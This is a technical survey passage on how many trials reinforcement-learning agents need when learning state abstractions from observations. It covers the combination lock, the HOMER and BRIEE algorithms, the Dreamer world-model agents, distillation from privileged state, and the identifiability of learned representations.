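A lock with ten steps illustrates how many trials random exploration can take. At each step the agent has ten actions, only one of which is right. A wrong action puts it in a dead end until the trial is over, and the only reward comes after the tenth right action. An agent that acts at random succeeds on average once in 10¹⁰ trials. A thousand simulated robots, each completing one trial a minute, would need about 19 years to run that many.

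The search is much shorter if the agent can tell whether it is still on track and can return to where it was by repeating its earlier actions. It tries actions at the first step until one keeps it on track, then repeats that action in every later trial while it experiments at the second step, and so on. Ten steps with at most ten attempts each take at most 100 trials. A lock with 100 steps takes at most 1,000 trials this way, although it has 10¹⁰⁰ possible action sequences.

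The difference comes from how much information each trial provides. Identifying one combination among 10¹⁰ takes 33 bits. With a sparse reward, a random trial almost always ends in the same failure, so it provides only about 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ bits on average. An attempt at a single step succeeds one time in ten, so it provides an average of 0.47 bits if the agent can see the result.

Whether the agent is on track depends on the latent state, so the agent needs an encoder to detect it. Misra and colleagues built a harder version of the lock, in which memorising a sequence of actions doesn't help. Each step has two on-track states with separately chosen right actions, and chance decides which state comes next. With 100 steps, the two right actions differ at about 90 of them, so a fixed sequence succeeds with a probability of at most 2⁻⁹⁰, or about 10⁻²⁷. The agent must instead read the state from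 an observation of 128 numbers, in which the state's label is mixed with noise and spread over all the numbers. As bait, the step into the dead end earns a reward of 0.1 half the time.

### How HOMER breaks the circle

HOMER, the algorithm of Misra and colleagues, works forward through the trial one step at a time. It builds a policy cover, which is a set of policies that includes, for each latent state, at least one that reaches the state with at least half the highest probability any policy could achieve.

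1. The agent runs a randomly chosen policy from the cover for step h − 1, takes a random action, and stores the observation o before the action, the action a, and the observation o′ after it.
2. It creates impostor transitions by replacing o′ with the next observation from a different stored transition.
3. A classifier learns to tell real transitions from impostors. It receives o′ only through an encoder that outputs one of a limited number of labels.
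4. For each label, the agent trains a policy that earns 1 for arriving at that label at step h, and 0 otherwise. These policies form the cover for step h.

After the last step, the agent uses the whole cover to learn a policy for the real reward.

The labels come out right because of what the classifier has to estimate. The best possible classifier gives a transition the probability

T(o′ | o, a) / [T(o′ | o, a) + ρ(o′)]

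of being real, where T is the chance of o′ following o and a, and ρ is how often o′ occurs among all the stored next observations. Take the first step of the simple lock, and suppose action 3 is the right one. Random actions lead to the on-track state 10% of the time and to the dead end 90% of the time. An on-track observation after action 3 is real with probability 1/(1 + 0.1) = 0.91, and after any other action with probability 0. For a dead-end observation, the figures are 0 after action 3 and 1/(1 + 0.9) = 0.53 after any other. A classifier cannot give these answers if its encoder puts both kinds of observation under one label, so training separates them before the agent has earned any reward.

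Fixing the random picture on the wall makes both T and ρ a hundred times smaller. This leaves the answer unchanged, so the encoder can merge images that differ only in the picture.

Misra and colleagues also examined whether other training signals could replace the classifier. Reconstruction can fail completely. Suppose there are two latent states, and each observation contains one bit that shows the state and many random bits. An encoder that can output only one bit reduces the reconstruction error just as much by storing a random bit as by storing the state. If one state is more common than the other, storing a random bit reduces the error more. An inverse model can merge states that the agent enters with the same action. A policy trained to reach the merged label can then always go to one of those states and never to the other. These are worst cases for algorithms built like HOMER, and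 the same signals may work well elsewhere.

The number of trials HOMER needs is guaranteed to grow only polynomially with the number of latent states, the number of actions, the length of a trial and ln|Φ|. Like the earlier bound from Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, this one does not include the number of possible observations. The guarantee requires a Block MDP, a set of candidate encoders that contains a suitable one, and a sufficiently rich set of policies. The agent must also be able to reach every latent state reasonably often. If η is the highest probability with which any policy reaches the hardest state to reach, the bound grows as 1/η³. If even the best policy reaches that state in only 1% of trials, this factor is a million.

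### BRIEE and the measured cost of the lock

HOMER explores the whole environment before it uses the reward. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Block MDPs* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2022) introduced BRIEE, which explores and pursues the reward at the same time. In each round, the agent collects data with its latest policy and then updates the encoder through adversarial training, as in a GAN. A discriminator searches for a function of the next observation that the encoder's current labels cannot predict. The encoder is then adjusted so that its labels predict every function found so far. These two steps repeat until the discriminator finds no more such functions.

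The agent next adds a bonus to the reward for each combination of label and action. The bonus is proportional to 1/√(λ + n), where n is the number of times the combination occurs in the data and λ is a constant, so rarer combinations get a larger bonus. The agent then plans with the sum of the reward and bonus to get the policy for the next round. BRIEE's guarantee holds even if the agent cannot reach every latent state.

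The two papers tested these algorithms on the harder lock, with ten actions per step.

| Method | How it explores | Longest lock solved |
|---|---|---|
| A2C and PPO, two standard policy-learning methods | Some randomness in its actions | 3 steps |
| The same with random network distillation | A bonus for observations on which a network's predictions are poor | 25 steps |
| LSVI-UCB with random features | A bonus based on fixed, unlearned features | 12 steps |
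| HOMER | A policy for each learned label | 100 steps |
| BRIEE | A bonus for rare combinations of learned label and action | 100 steps |

Misra and colleagues stopped every method after 10 million trials. They also ran the earlier Block MDP algorithm by Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues. It failed on locks of every length because it never learned to separate the two on-track states. The lock violates the assumptions behind that algorithm's guarantee.

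BRIEE needed fewer trials than HOMER at every length. Zhang, Song and colleagues took HOMER's results from the earlier paper, which counted trials until the policy earned half the best return. They counted BRIEE's trials until it earned the full return, so the comparison favours HOMER, if anything. On a lock with 30 steps, they also replaced the bait with a reward for every step on track, and BRIEE learned about twice as fast. HOMER couldn't have benefited, since it ignores rewards while exploring. In another test, each observation corresponded to a random mixture of latent states, which breaks the Block MDP assumption. BRIEE still matched a method that was given the true features.

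All these locks have only three latent states per step, and a linear encoder can recover the state from the observations. The experiments are a demanding test of exploration, but they provide little evidence about learning an encoder from camera images.

### Trials and computing time are different costs

The guarantees differ much more than the results do. In the table, N is the number of latent states, and the formulas leave out constants and most logarithms. OLIVE is an earlier algorithm by Jiang and colleagues.

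| Algorithm | Bound on the number of trials | Practical to run? |
|---|---|---|
| OLIVE | N³H³\|A\|² ln\|Φ\| / ε² | No |
| HOMER | N⁶H\|A\| (N²\|A\|³ + ln\|Φ\|) / min(η³, ε²) | Yes |
| BRIEE | N⁸H⁹\|A\|¹⁴ ln\|Φ\| / ε⁴ | Yes |

For the lock with 100 steps, even if N counts only the three latent states of a single step, the term N⁸H|A|⁴ in HOMER's bound is about 7 × 10⁹. The corresponding product in BRIEE's bound is about 7 × 10³⁵, although BRIEE needed fewer trials than HOMER. The bounds prove that the number of trials needed does not grow exponentially with the length of the lock, but they don't predict how many an algorithm will use.

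They also do not guarantee the hundredfold saving. For the 200 latent states of the two rooms, N⁸ is 2.6 × 10¹⁸. Treating each raw image as a separate state gives only 100,000 state-action pairs, so learning that way has a far better worst-case guarantee. Learning an abstraction has a provable advantage only when the number of possible observations is enormous, as it is for real camera images.

OLIVE needs few trials and has the best bound of the three. But it is computationally intractable, even when the agent sees the states directly, because working out what to do after each trial can take impossibly long. HOMER and BRIEE avoid this by reducing the work to ordinary training problems. Their guarantees assume that the computer solves those problems well. Neural networks often do in practice, but there is no proof that they always will.

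Some hardness results concern only this computing time. In *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability*, Karimi and Tan (2025) study agents whose action values are exactly linear in given features for every policy in some set. When the set contains greedy policies, which always take the highest-scoring action, they prove that finding a near-optimal policy is NP-hard, and that result still stands. When the set contains softmax policies, which choose actions at random but favour high-scoring ones, they prove that the computing time must grow almost exponentially in the cube root of the number of features. The second proof assumes a randomised version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time.

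In October 2026, that assumption turned out to be false. Anthropic (2026), in *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, gave an algorithm that needs less than exponential time and uses no randomness, so it refutes the randomised version too. OpenAI announced its own refutation the same month. Karimi and Tan's second theorem has therefore lost its support, although nobody has shown that the learning problem is easy. The refutation also doesn't make today's computations faster. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

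Lower bounds on the number of trials don't depend on such assumptions. They are based on how much information the agent can get from its trials, which a faster computer can't increase.

### Known dynamics behind unfamiliar observations

HOMER and BRIEE rely on the number of latent states being small. Many environments have too many latent states to list but are still learnable when the agent sees the states, because some other structure connects them. Amortila and colleagues asked whether such environments stay learnable when the agent sees only observations. They kept the assumption that each observation comes from a single latent state, and counted a type of environment as tractable if the number of extra trials is at most polynomial in the original number and ln|Φ|. Most of the well-studied types are not tractable by this definition.

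Their central example is a forest of 1,024 binary trees, each with 1,024 leaves. Every trial starts at the root of a random tree. The agent goes left or right ten times and earns a reward of 1 only if the number of the leaf it reaches equals the number of its tree. The agent knows these rules, so if it can see which tree it is in, it can walk to the matching leaf without any practice trials.

Now suppose each observation shows the tree's number plus a fixed unknown shift, wrapping around after the last tree. An agent that sees the number 37 could be in any of the 1,024 trees. Each trial tests one possible shift, and a failure rules out only that shift, so the agent needs about 500 trials on average. This is far more than the logarithm of the number of candidate encoders, since ln 1,024 is about 7. A single observation labelled with its true tree would reveal the shift, so training with privileged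 state can avoid these trials.

By the general theorem, an agent with |Φ| candidate encoders may need a number of trials proportional to |Φ| / ln|Φ|. This number grows exponentially in ln|Φ|, which was supposed to measure how many trials it takes to choose an encoder.

| What the agent can rely on in the latent dynamics | Still tractable behind observations? |
|---|---|
| Few latent states | Yes |
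| Known dynamics without chance | Yes |
| Known dynamics with chance | No |
| A small grouping of states with the same optimal action values | No |
| A small bisimulation | Unknown |

When the dynamics are known and involve no chance, the problem is easy because the agent can plan its actions in advance and carry them out without observing anything. In the forest, only the starting tree is chosen by chance, but that is enough to make observations necessary.

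The last two rows bear on the choice of criterion. An abstraction that preserves only optimal action values may be very small, but the agent needs a good encoder to use it, and those values constrain the encoder too little to help the agent learn the encoder. Assumptions about how states lead to one another can help more, but they don't always. Amortila and colleagues prove a positive result for environments in which one fixed distribution over next states covers every possible transition reasonably well. Some of these environments have very many latent states.

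This is consistent with HOMER's guarantee, which is polynomial in the number of latent states. The forest has about two million latent states, so the bound allows far more than 500 trials. The two rooms have 200 latent states, which is few enough to be tractable.

### When the agent already has a good representation

An agent with a good encoder can still need many trials to learn. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) prove this in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* They give the agent a fixed list of features for each state and action, from which a linear formula predicts every action value to within a small error δ, and show that the agent may still need a number of trials that grows exponentially with H.

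One example is a binary tree in which one leaf earns a reward of 1 and the others earn nothing. A tree with 30 levels has 2²⁹ leaves, or about 540 million, and the agent has to search them until it finds the rewarded one. Each state's features form a vector in a random direction, and random directions are almost perpendicular in a space with many dimensions. The rewarded leaf's vector therefore has a dot product close to 1 with itself and close to 0 with every other leaf's vector. Used as the weights of a linear formula, it predicts all the values at the last level almost perfectly, and the same method works at every other level. The number of features needed grows only in proportion to H/δ², where H is the number of levels and δ is the allowed prediction error. But the features don't indicate which leaf has the reward, so the agent can't find the right weights without searching.

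Du, Kakade and colleagues attribute the agent's difficulty to a distribution mismatch. Fitting the weights would be easy with data from the right part of the tree, but the agent doesn't know which part that is. The difficulty isn't exploration in the usual sense, because the agent in this proof knows the whole tree and can jump to any state.

Learning can take many trials even when the features can express the best policy exactly. In the tree, one feature is enough, with the value +1 for "left" and −1 for "right", because one weight per level then describes the path to the reward. But the agent still has to search for the weights. Learning takes only polynomially many trials if the features predict the optimal action values exactly and the environment is deterministic, or if the agent can watch an expert follow the best policy.

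A lock with ten steps and ten actions has 10¹⁰ action sequences, and a tree with ten branches at each of ten levels has the same number of leaves. But all the failed sequences in the lock end in the same dead end, and the agent can notice a mistake at once, whereas every path in the tree leads to a different state, and no path looks better than another until it ends. A good encoder helps so much in the lock because it merges states. The features in the tree merge none, and the number of states grows exponentially with depth. The hundredfold saving therefore requires an encoder that outputs few abstract states, which accurate predictions alone do not guarantee.

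### What neural networks add to the cost

The proofs describe worst cases, but learning from images can also be the main difficulty in experiments. Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025), in *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, built test environments called pharos, in which an agent can observe the same MDP either as a short list of state variables or as pixels. They calculated standard measures of difficulty for each MDP, such as its diameter, which is the expected number of steps between the two states hardest to travel between. These measures predicted the performance of deep reinforcement learning poorly, and the form of the observations often mattered more than the difficulty of the MDP itself.

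One reason is that the data change as the agent learns. BRIEE's encoder is guaranteed to be accurate only for the kind of data the agent has already collected, and Zhang, Song and colleagues note that only better coverage in later rounds can repair its gaps. In the two rooms, suppose the agent first picks up the key when the replay buffer holds 99,000 steps, and then holds it for the next 1,000. On average, only 1% of a random training batch then shows the agent holding the key, so an encoder that ignores the key still fits almost all the data. Kurutach and colleagues avoided part of this problem by manually lengthening the particle's steps so that random exploration would carry the key to the door.

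Small errors also matter more in a long trial than in a single prediction. Li calls this error amplification and considers it and exploration the two basic challenges of reinforcement learning. If an encoder mislabels 1% of observations independently, only 37% of 100-step trials have no wrong labels. In the lock, one wrong label can send the agent to the dead end.

Finally, a network can lose its ability to learn. Its features may collapse early in training, when rewards are rare, and the policy can then settle on poor behaviour even after better data arrive. Conserva and colleagues cite several studies in which resetting a network to random weights during training reduced the number of samples it needed. The reset keeps the replay buffer, so the network can relearn from stored steps, though this takes more computing time.

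## How many trials it takes in practice, and what lowers the number

The number of trials that working systems used is a better guide for planning a project than worst-case bounds, which BRIEE's results on the combination lock showed to be a poor one. However, papers count trials in different units.

### What the published numbers count

Many simulators repeat each action for several frames. In most Atari experiments, the agent chooses an action once every four frames, but papers often count every frame as an environment step. Dividing the number of frames by the number of repeats gives the number of actions the agent chose.

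Hafner and colleagues trained every DreamerV3 agent on a single A100 graphics processor, with these budgets:

| Benchmark | Frames per run | Actions per run | Processor days per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari 100k, one game | 400,000 | 100,000 | 0.1 |
| Controlling a simulated body from images | 1 million | 500,000 | 0.1 |
| DMLab, tasks in three-dimensional spaces | 100 million | 25 million | 2.9 |
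| ProcGen, games with randomised levels | 50 million | 50 million | 16.1 |
| Atari with the full budget, one game | 200 million | 50 million | 7.7 |
| Minecraft | 100 million | 100 million | 8.9 |

Each benchmark fixes the amount of experience in advance, so the table shows how much the agent had, which may be more or less than it needed. Each figure is for a single run. Most of these experiments used five runs, and a team still choosing its settings will need many more.

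Atari games run at 60 frames a second, so 400,000 frames are just under two hours of play and 200 million are 39 days.

### Two hours of Atari

Kaiser and colleagues introduced Atari 100k, with its 26 games, in 2019. They presented it together with SimPLe, an agent that learns to predict a game's next images and rewards and then practises inside those predictions. Hafner and colleagues compiled these results, with random play at 0% and a human player at 100%:

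| Agent | Mean | Median | Processor days per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, which has no world model | 11% | 2% | – |
| SimPLe | 33% | 13% | 5.0 |
| SPR, which has no imagined practice | 62% | 40% | 0.1 |
| TWM | 96% | 51% | 0.4 |
| IRIS | 105% | 29% | 3.5 |
| DreamerV3 | 125% | 49% | 0.1 |
| EfficientZero | 190% | 109% | 0.6 |

EfficientZero's scores are not directly comparable because its developers changed the game settings, such as by using sharper images and restarting levels early. The earlier comparison with JEDI used a lower mean of 113% for DreamerV3.

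An agent can have a mean above 100% and still score below a person in most games. DreamerV3's mean was 125%, but it beat the human score in only seven of the 26 games. Its scores of over 600% in both *Boxing* and *Krull* contributed about 50 of those 125 percentage points. Its median of 49% is closer to what one should expect in a new game.

Newer agents have not clearly improved on the record. JEDI's 145% in 2026 was below the 162% that TWISTER reached in 2025. Some of the newest work instead tries to build a single agent for all the games. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built one in *MIXTURE-OF-WORLD MODELS*, using several encoders, each shared by a group of similar games, and several prediction networks. A router selects a few of those networks for each game. The agent averaged 110.4%, compared with 114.2% for 26 separate agents of an earlier type called STORM, and its files took up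 half the space. It still used 100,000 actions per game, or 2.6 million in all, so sharing a model did not reduce the number of trials. A single STORM model given only a label for the current game failed to learn properly.

### Whether a larger model needs less data

Kim (2026), in *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, tested whether larger world models make better use of the same 100,000 recorded actions. The recordings came from an expert policy that took random actions often at first and almost never by the end, so about 9% of all actions were random. Kim trained a separate model for each game, with 2 to 96 layers, and measured how well it predicted recordings outside its training data.

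Larger models predicted better in 12 of the 26 games. In six, including *Breakout* and *Ms. Pac-Man*, they overfitted and predicted worse. In two, predictions got worse and then recovered as model size increased, and in the remaining six a small model was already good enough. When one model was trained on all 26 games, making it larger never made its predictions worse once it was large enough to fit its training data. The variety of games seems to protect against overfitting. But at equal size, the joint model predicted less accurately than the single-game models in each of the four games that Kim compared.

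Policies trained inside the best single-game models reached a median score of 0.77, where 0 is random play and 1 is the expert's score. This can't be compared with the percentages above, which use a human player instead of the expert as the reference. The budget of 100,000 actions also excludes the hundreds of millions of steps the expert had practised for.

### Fifty-eight days of Minecraft

To find a diamond in Minecraft, a player must obtain a chain of 12 items in a randomly generated world, from logs to an iron pickaxe and finally the diamond. DreamerV3 earned a reward of 1 for each new item in a trial. It found at least one diamond within 100 million actions in all ten training runs, while PPO and two other agents without world models found none.

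At Minecraft's 20 actions a second, 100 million actions take about 1,390 hours, or 58 days. (The DreamerV3 paper gives about 100 days, which doesn't fit that rate.) Experienced players need about 20 minutes to find a diamond, roughly 1/4,000 of that time. But the 58 days include everything DreamerV3 had to learn from nothing, while the 20 minutes leave out the hours the players had already spent gaining experience.

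The interfaces differed too. A person crafts by moving items around a menu with the mouse, whereas DreamerV3 crafted an item with a single action. It also received its inventory as a list of numbers and could break blocks without holding a key down for long.

The finished agent is a better comparison, and it still does far worse than a person despite its easier controls. By the end of training, DreamerV3 found a diamond in one of every 250 trials (0.4%). A trial lasts up to 30 minutes, so that is up to 125 hours of play per diamond.

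### Replacing trials with computing

DreamerV3 needs real trials only for its world model, because its policy practises on imagined trajectories. On Atari 100k, the agent trains on each real step about 128 times. If each replayed step starts an imagined trajectory of 15 steps, the policy practises on

100,000 × 128 × 15 = 192 million imagined steps,

or 1,920 for every real one. The whole run takes about 2.4 hours on one processor, only slightly longer than the two hours of play it learns from.

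On DMLab, DreamerV3 reached 71% of human performance after 100 million frames. IMPALA, an agent without a world model, reached 31% after the same number and 66% after a billion, so DreamerV3 did slightly better with a tenth of the data. Hafner and colleagues also found that larger models and more updates per real step both reduced the number of real steps needed. A team can therefore use more computing to reduce the number of trials, at least while the agent keeps collecting new data. This may fail with a small fixed set of recordings, as Kim's six overfitted games show.

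Imagined practice has two main weaknesses. A policy can learn to exploit errors in the world model, as GameGAN's agents did when they ran into walls. And a world model cannot supply a reward that the agent has never come across. Deep Sea is an exploration test in which only one sequence of actions leads to the main reward, as in the combination lock. DreamerV3 scored 0 on it, while Bootstrapped DQN, which explores by keeping several estimates of each action's value, scored a perfect 1. DreamerV3 also scored 0 in *Freeway*, an Atari game in which a chicken earns points only by crossing a busy road. IRIS scored 31 there, but its developers had adjusted its exploration for that one game.

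### Learning from recorded play

Recordings of people can supply the rare successes that an agent would take very long to find. Dreamer 4, the Minecraft agent in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), never played the game during training. Its only game data came from 2,541 hours of play recorded by paid players, including video, mouse and keyboard actions, and a log of events such as crafting an item.

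1. **World model pretraining.** An encoder learns to compress each image into 8,192 numbers, from which an image decoder rebuilds it. To make the encoder more robust, training hides up to 90% of the image. The encoder then stays fixed while a second network learns to predict the next abstract state by removing noise, given the earlier states and actions. It needs only four passes per image, compared with 64 or more for a typical diffusion model.
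2. **Agent finetuning.** The designers defined 20 tasks, such as mining iron ore, and the event log shows when a player completed one. The network receives a task as an extra input and learns to predict the player's actions and the reward. The part that predicts the next state has no access to the task. Otherwise, it might learn to predict that iron will appear because the agent is looking for iron.
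3. **Imagination training.** The world model stays fixed and generates trajectories that start from recorded situations. The policy chooses the actions and the reward model scores them. Reinforcement learning then makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected. A penalty keeps the policy close to the one from the second phase, so that it doesn't stray too far from reasonable behaviour.

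Hafner and colleagues tested the finished Dreamer 4 agent in 1,000 new worlds for up to 60 minutes each. It received only images and used the mouse and keyboard like a person. The table gives the share of trials in which each agent obtained an item.

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, which imitates players in 270,000 hours of web video | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Imitation of the recorded players, from scratch | 53.8% | 0.6% | 0% |
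| The same, starting from the vision-language model Gemma 3 | 76.7% | 11.2% | 0% |
| The same, starting from the world model (phases 1 and 2) | 89.4% | 16.9% | 0% |
| Dreamer 4 (all three phases) | 90.1% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

For the iron pickaxe, the first phase helped most. Starting from the world model raised the success rate of imitation from 0.6% to 16.9%, and imagined practice added another 12 points. Only the full agent found diamonds. It succeeded in just seven trials (0.7%), so the true rate could easily be half or twice as high. In those trials it took 20.7 minutes on average, about as long as an experienced player needs.

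Dreamer 4 also had help with planning. During the test, it followed a fixed list of 25 subtasks, from mining ten logs to mining the diamond. The designers therefore supplied the long-range plan, which an abstraction should make easier to find. Without task inputs, the agent from the second phase obtained the iron pickaxe in 0.1% of trials instead of 16.9%.

Learning without interaction can still take more experience than learning with it. At 20 frames a second, the 2,541 hours of human play contain 183 million frames, almost twice as many as DreamerV3's 100 million steps, and the players had already done the exploring. This is still far less experience than was needed by the version of VPT that finds diamonds, which took 194,000 hours of its own play on top of the web videos.

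### How many recordings need action labels

Video is easy to find, but most of it comes without a record of which keys the player pressed. Hafner and colleagues therefore trained the world model on all the video but gave it the actions for only part of it. They then measured how closely its predictions matched what happened after a given sequence of actions. On their scale, a model trained without actions scores 0% and one trained with all of them scores 100%.

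| Training data with actions | Accuracy by pixel error | Accuracy by image structure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 53% | 75% |
| 100 hours | 85% | 100% |
| The main game world only, tested in two other regions | 76% | 80% |

So action labels for 4% of the video were almost enough. In the test in the last row, the model had action labels only for video of the main game world, with its forests, deserts and oceans. It saw the two other regions, one full of lava and the other of black towers, only in unlabelled video, but could still predict fairly well what an action would do there. An earlier model that had no video of the lava region predicted it poorly, so the unlabelled video was needed. These tests covered only the world model, and nobody trained an agent with only 100 hours of labels.

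A person also played inside the world model, which is a more direct test of whether it had learned the game's rules. The player attempted 16 tasks, such as building a wall and riding a boat, and completed 14. Players completed five of the tasks in Oasis and none in Lucid, two earlier Minecraft models. When the player placed a few blocks, Oasis often added large structures that nobody had built. Dreamer 4's main weaknesses were a memory of only 9.6 seconds and inventory items that sometimes changed by themselves.

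All this takes a lot of computing. Dreamer 4's models have two billion parameters, and training used between 256 and 1,024 of Google's TPU v5p processors, whereas DreamerV3 learned Minecraft on a single graphics processor.

### Robots

A method that needs no new trials is attractive for robots because a half-trained policy can damage the machine. Hafner and colleagues trained the same kind of world model on 180 hours of robot recordings, and people could then steer an arm simulated by the model to pick up objects or turn over a bowl. Hafner and colleagues did not train a policy for a physical robot this way.

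Zhang and colleagues' agent learned 50 simulated robot-arm tasks from images. After 300,000 steps per task, or 15 million in total, it succeeded in 74.5% of trials. The best earlier method in their comparison reached 72.9% after 100 million steps, even though it received the objects' positions directly. The comparison favors the new agent, however, because it had 500 steps to complete each trial while the earlier methods had 150.

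*World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), gives DayDreamer, which applies Dreamer's approach to physical robots, as a typical use of world models in robotics. It also mentions V-JEPA 2, a pretrained model that robots can use for planning. It lists errors that build up over long predictions and the transfer from simulation to reality among the remaining problems.

### Showing the learner the true state

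A simulator can also save trials by revealing its latent states after each training trial. The lower bound of Amortila and colleagues applies when the agent must work out the right encoder from observations and rewards alone. With the latent states revealed, every image is labelled with its correct state, and learning the encoder becomes an ordinary classification problem. Their algorithm, O2L, works in rounds.

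1. A classifier chooses an encoder based on all the labelled images so far.
2. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm starts afresh and runs K trials, treating the encoder's outputs as the true states.
3. The classifier receives the images and latent states from one of these trials.

After T rounds, the expected gap between the resulting policy's return and the best possible return is at most

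(gap for the same algorithm with the true states after K trials) + 2K · E / T,

where E limits how many images the classifier can be expected to mislabel over all the rounds. Apart from logarithmic factors, E grows in proportion to H ln|Φ|, where H is the length of a trial and |Φ| is the number of candidate encoders. Going from 1,024 candidates to about a million doubles ln|Φ|. Without revealed states, the lower bound of |Φ| / ln|Φ| trials rises 512-fold.

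The first term in the sum remains, so revealed states make it easier to learn the encoder but not to find the reward. In the binary tree described earlier, the agent would still have to search the leaves.

### Copying an expert that sees everything

A common way to use privileged state is distillation. An expert policy first learns from the true state, which is usually much easier than learning from images. A student then learns to choose the same actions from images alone. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) compared distillation with reinforcement learning directly from images on three simulated bodies: a two-legged walker, a dog and a humanoid. The student and the reinforcement learner both received the last few images at each step.

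When the simulation had no randomness, distillation gave the best policies on all three bodies and took less computing time, even including the expert's training. It worked best with DAgger, in which the student acts and the expert supplies the action it would have chosen in each situation the student reaches. Copying recordings of the expert's own trials worked about as well for the walker but worse for the dog and the humanoid.

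As Song and colleagues added more random noise to the motors, learning directly from images overtook distillation. More past images sometimes helped reinforcement learning but not the distillation student.

They explain this with a Block MDP in which each observation is unreliable with a small probability δ. If the dynamics are deterministic, earlier observations still help to establish the current state, so a student with access to the full history soon knows almost as much as the expert. Its expected loss is at most proportional to δ, however long the trial lasts. If the dynamics are random, earlier observations can become useless. In the worst case, even the best student must behave differently from the expert in a share of trials that grows with δH, where H is the number of steps per trial. With δ = 0.01 and H = 100, that share can be large.

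Reinforcement learning is less affected because it does not have to imitate an expert. An expert that knows exactly where a cliff edge is can walk right beside it. A student with blurred images would do better to keep its distance, but the expert never demonstrates that. Similarly, an expert that knows where a hidden key is never demonstrates how to search for it. Song and colleagues describe the failure to teach such information-gathering as a well-documented problem with distillation.

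One remedy is to train the expert with more motor noise than the student will face. Students facing noise of 0.2 learned best from an expert trained with more. The benefit was large for the humanoid and modest for the dog, and it disappeared when the simulation had no noise. An expert used to noise tends to take similar actions in similar states, so a student that confuses two such states makes a smaller mistake.

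These experiments measured computing time, so they don't show how many trials distillation saves. In theory the saving can be very large. If identifying the state requires the last L observations and actions, learning without privileged state can take a number of samples proportional to |A|ᴸ. With five actions and L = 10, this is about ten million. An algorithm by Cai and colleagues avoids this exponential growth when the latent states are available during training.

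### A worked budget

Suppose a team wants a simulated robot arm to use camera images to take a key from a tray and unlock a drawer. A trial lasts 20 seconds at ten actions a second, so it has 200 actions. The team can run 16 copies of the simulator at 50 actions a second each, or 800 actions a second in total.

The team should first check how often trials will earn a reward. Suppose that random actions pick up the key in one trial out of 100, and that an arm already holding the key opens the drawer in one trial out of 100. Then one trial in 10,000 succeeds from the normal starting position. Collecting 100 successes would take a million trials, or 200 million actions, which would take the simulators almost three days. If half the trials start with the key already in the gripper, about one trial in 200 succeeds overall, and collecting 100 successes takes under an hour and a half.

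For the learning itself, DreamerV3's budget of 500,000 actions for controlling simulated bodies is a reasonable low estimate, and its 25 million for DMLab is a cautious high one. The team needs 20 runs to compare four settings with five random seeds each.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Trials per run | 2,500 | 125,000 |
| Actions in 20 runs | 10 million | 500 million |
| Time on the simulators | 3.5 hours | 7.2 days |
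| Processor time at DreamerV3's rates | 2 days | 58 days |
| Time on one physical arm, at one trial a minute | 35 days | 4.8 years |

With one graphics processor, training the networks takes far longer than running the simulators, so a second processor would help more than a faster simulator. Testing also uses trials, and the team needs roughly 250 per policy to measure a success rate of about 80% to within five percentage points. Testing 20 policies takes a million actions, a tenth of the low estimate.

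The simulator provides the key's true position, so the team could also train an expert on the true positions and distil it into a student policy. This is most promising if the arm moves predictably and the key is always visible to the camera. If the key is sometimes hidden, the team should compare the student with a policy trained directly on images.

It makes sense to run the low estimate of trials first and then look at the stored trials. If the arm has opened the drawer many times but the policy still fails, a larger model or more updates per step may help. If the drawer has hardly ever opened, changing the starting positions or recording demonstrations would help more. Ten hours of successful 20-second demonstrations would provide 1,800 examples, as many as random actions would produce in 18 million trials from the normal start.

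## Checking what a learned abstraction contains

The labels or numbers that a trained encoder outputs have no stated meaning. The team with the robot arm may want to know whether those numbers record the key, whether the policy uses that record, and whether the world model predicts the key's movement correctly. The team can't learn any of this from the policy's success rate. It needs separate checks, which range from an hour's work on stored images to days of extra training.

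### Why the numbers have no fixed meaning

Training determines what information the abstract states carry, but usually not how they encode it. Suppose an encoder has learned four labels, one for each combination of room and key. Renaming the labels consistently in the encoder, the transition table and the policy changes neither the predictions nor the loss. There are 24 ways to assign the four labels, so label 3 may mean "left room with the key" after one training run and something else after the next.

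Lists of numbers allow even more freedom. Suppose an abstract state consists of two independent numbers, the position u of a cup and the position v of a knife, both with the same bell-shaped distribution. Another encoder could output (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2 instead. This rotates the abstract states by 45 degrees and flips one axis, without changing the distances between them or their overall distribution. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) uses the cup and knife to show why this mixing matters. A robot has to slide the cup to the left and keep the knife still. If it changes only the first mixed number by 1, both objects move by 0.71.

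The training loss can be equally low whether or not the encoder mixes the true state variables. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) proves this for latent states that change as s′ = As + Ba + noise, where A and B are matrices. For any rotation Q, an encoder that outputs Qs reaches the same minimum loss as one that outputs s, as long as the world model uses QAQᵀ and QB in place of A and B. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) restates a more general theorem by Locatello and colleagues. Without some supervision or built-in assumptions, no method is guaranteed to separate the true factors, however much data it has.

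Planning may still work when each number in the abstract state mixes several latent variables. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) analyses a method that predicts the next abstract state while keeping the abstract states in a bell-shaped distribution. If its abstract states are a rotated copy of the latent states, a planner can still use any objective that rotation leaves unchanged, such as the distance to a goal. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) therefore treats models that differ only in such ways as equivalent. Mixing is a problem for people who want to interpret the individual numbers, and for controllers that need to change one variable at a time.

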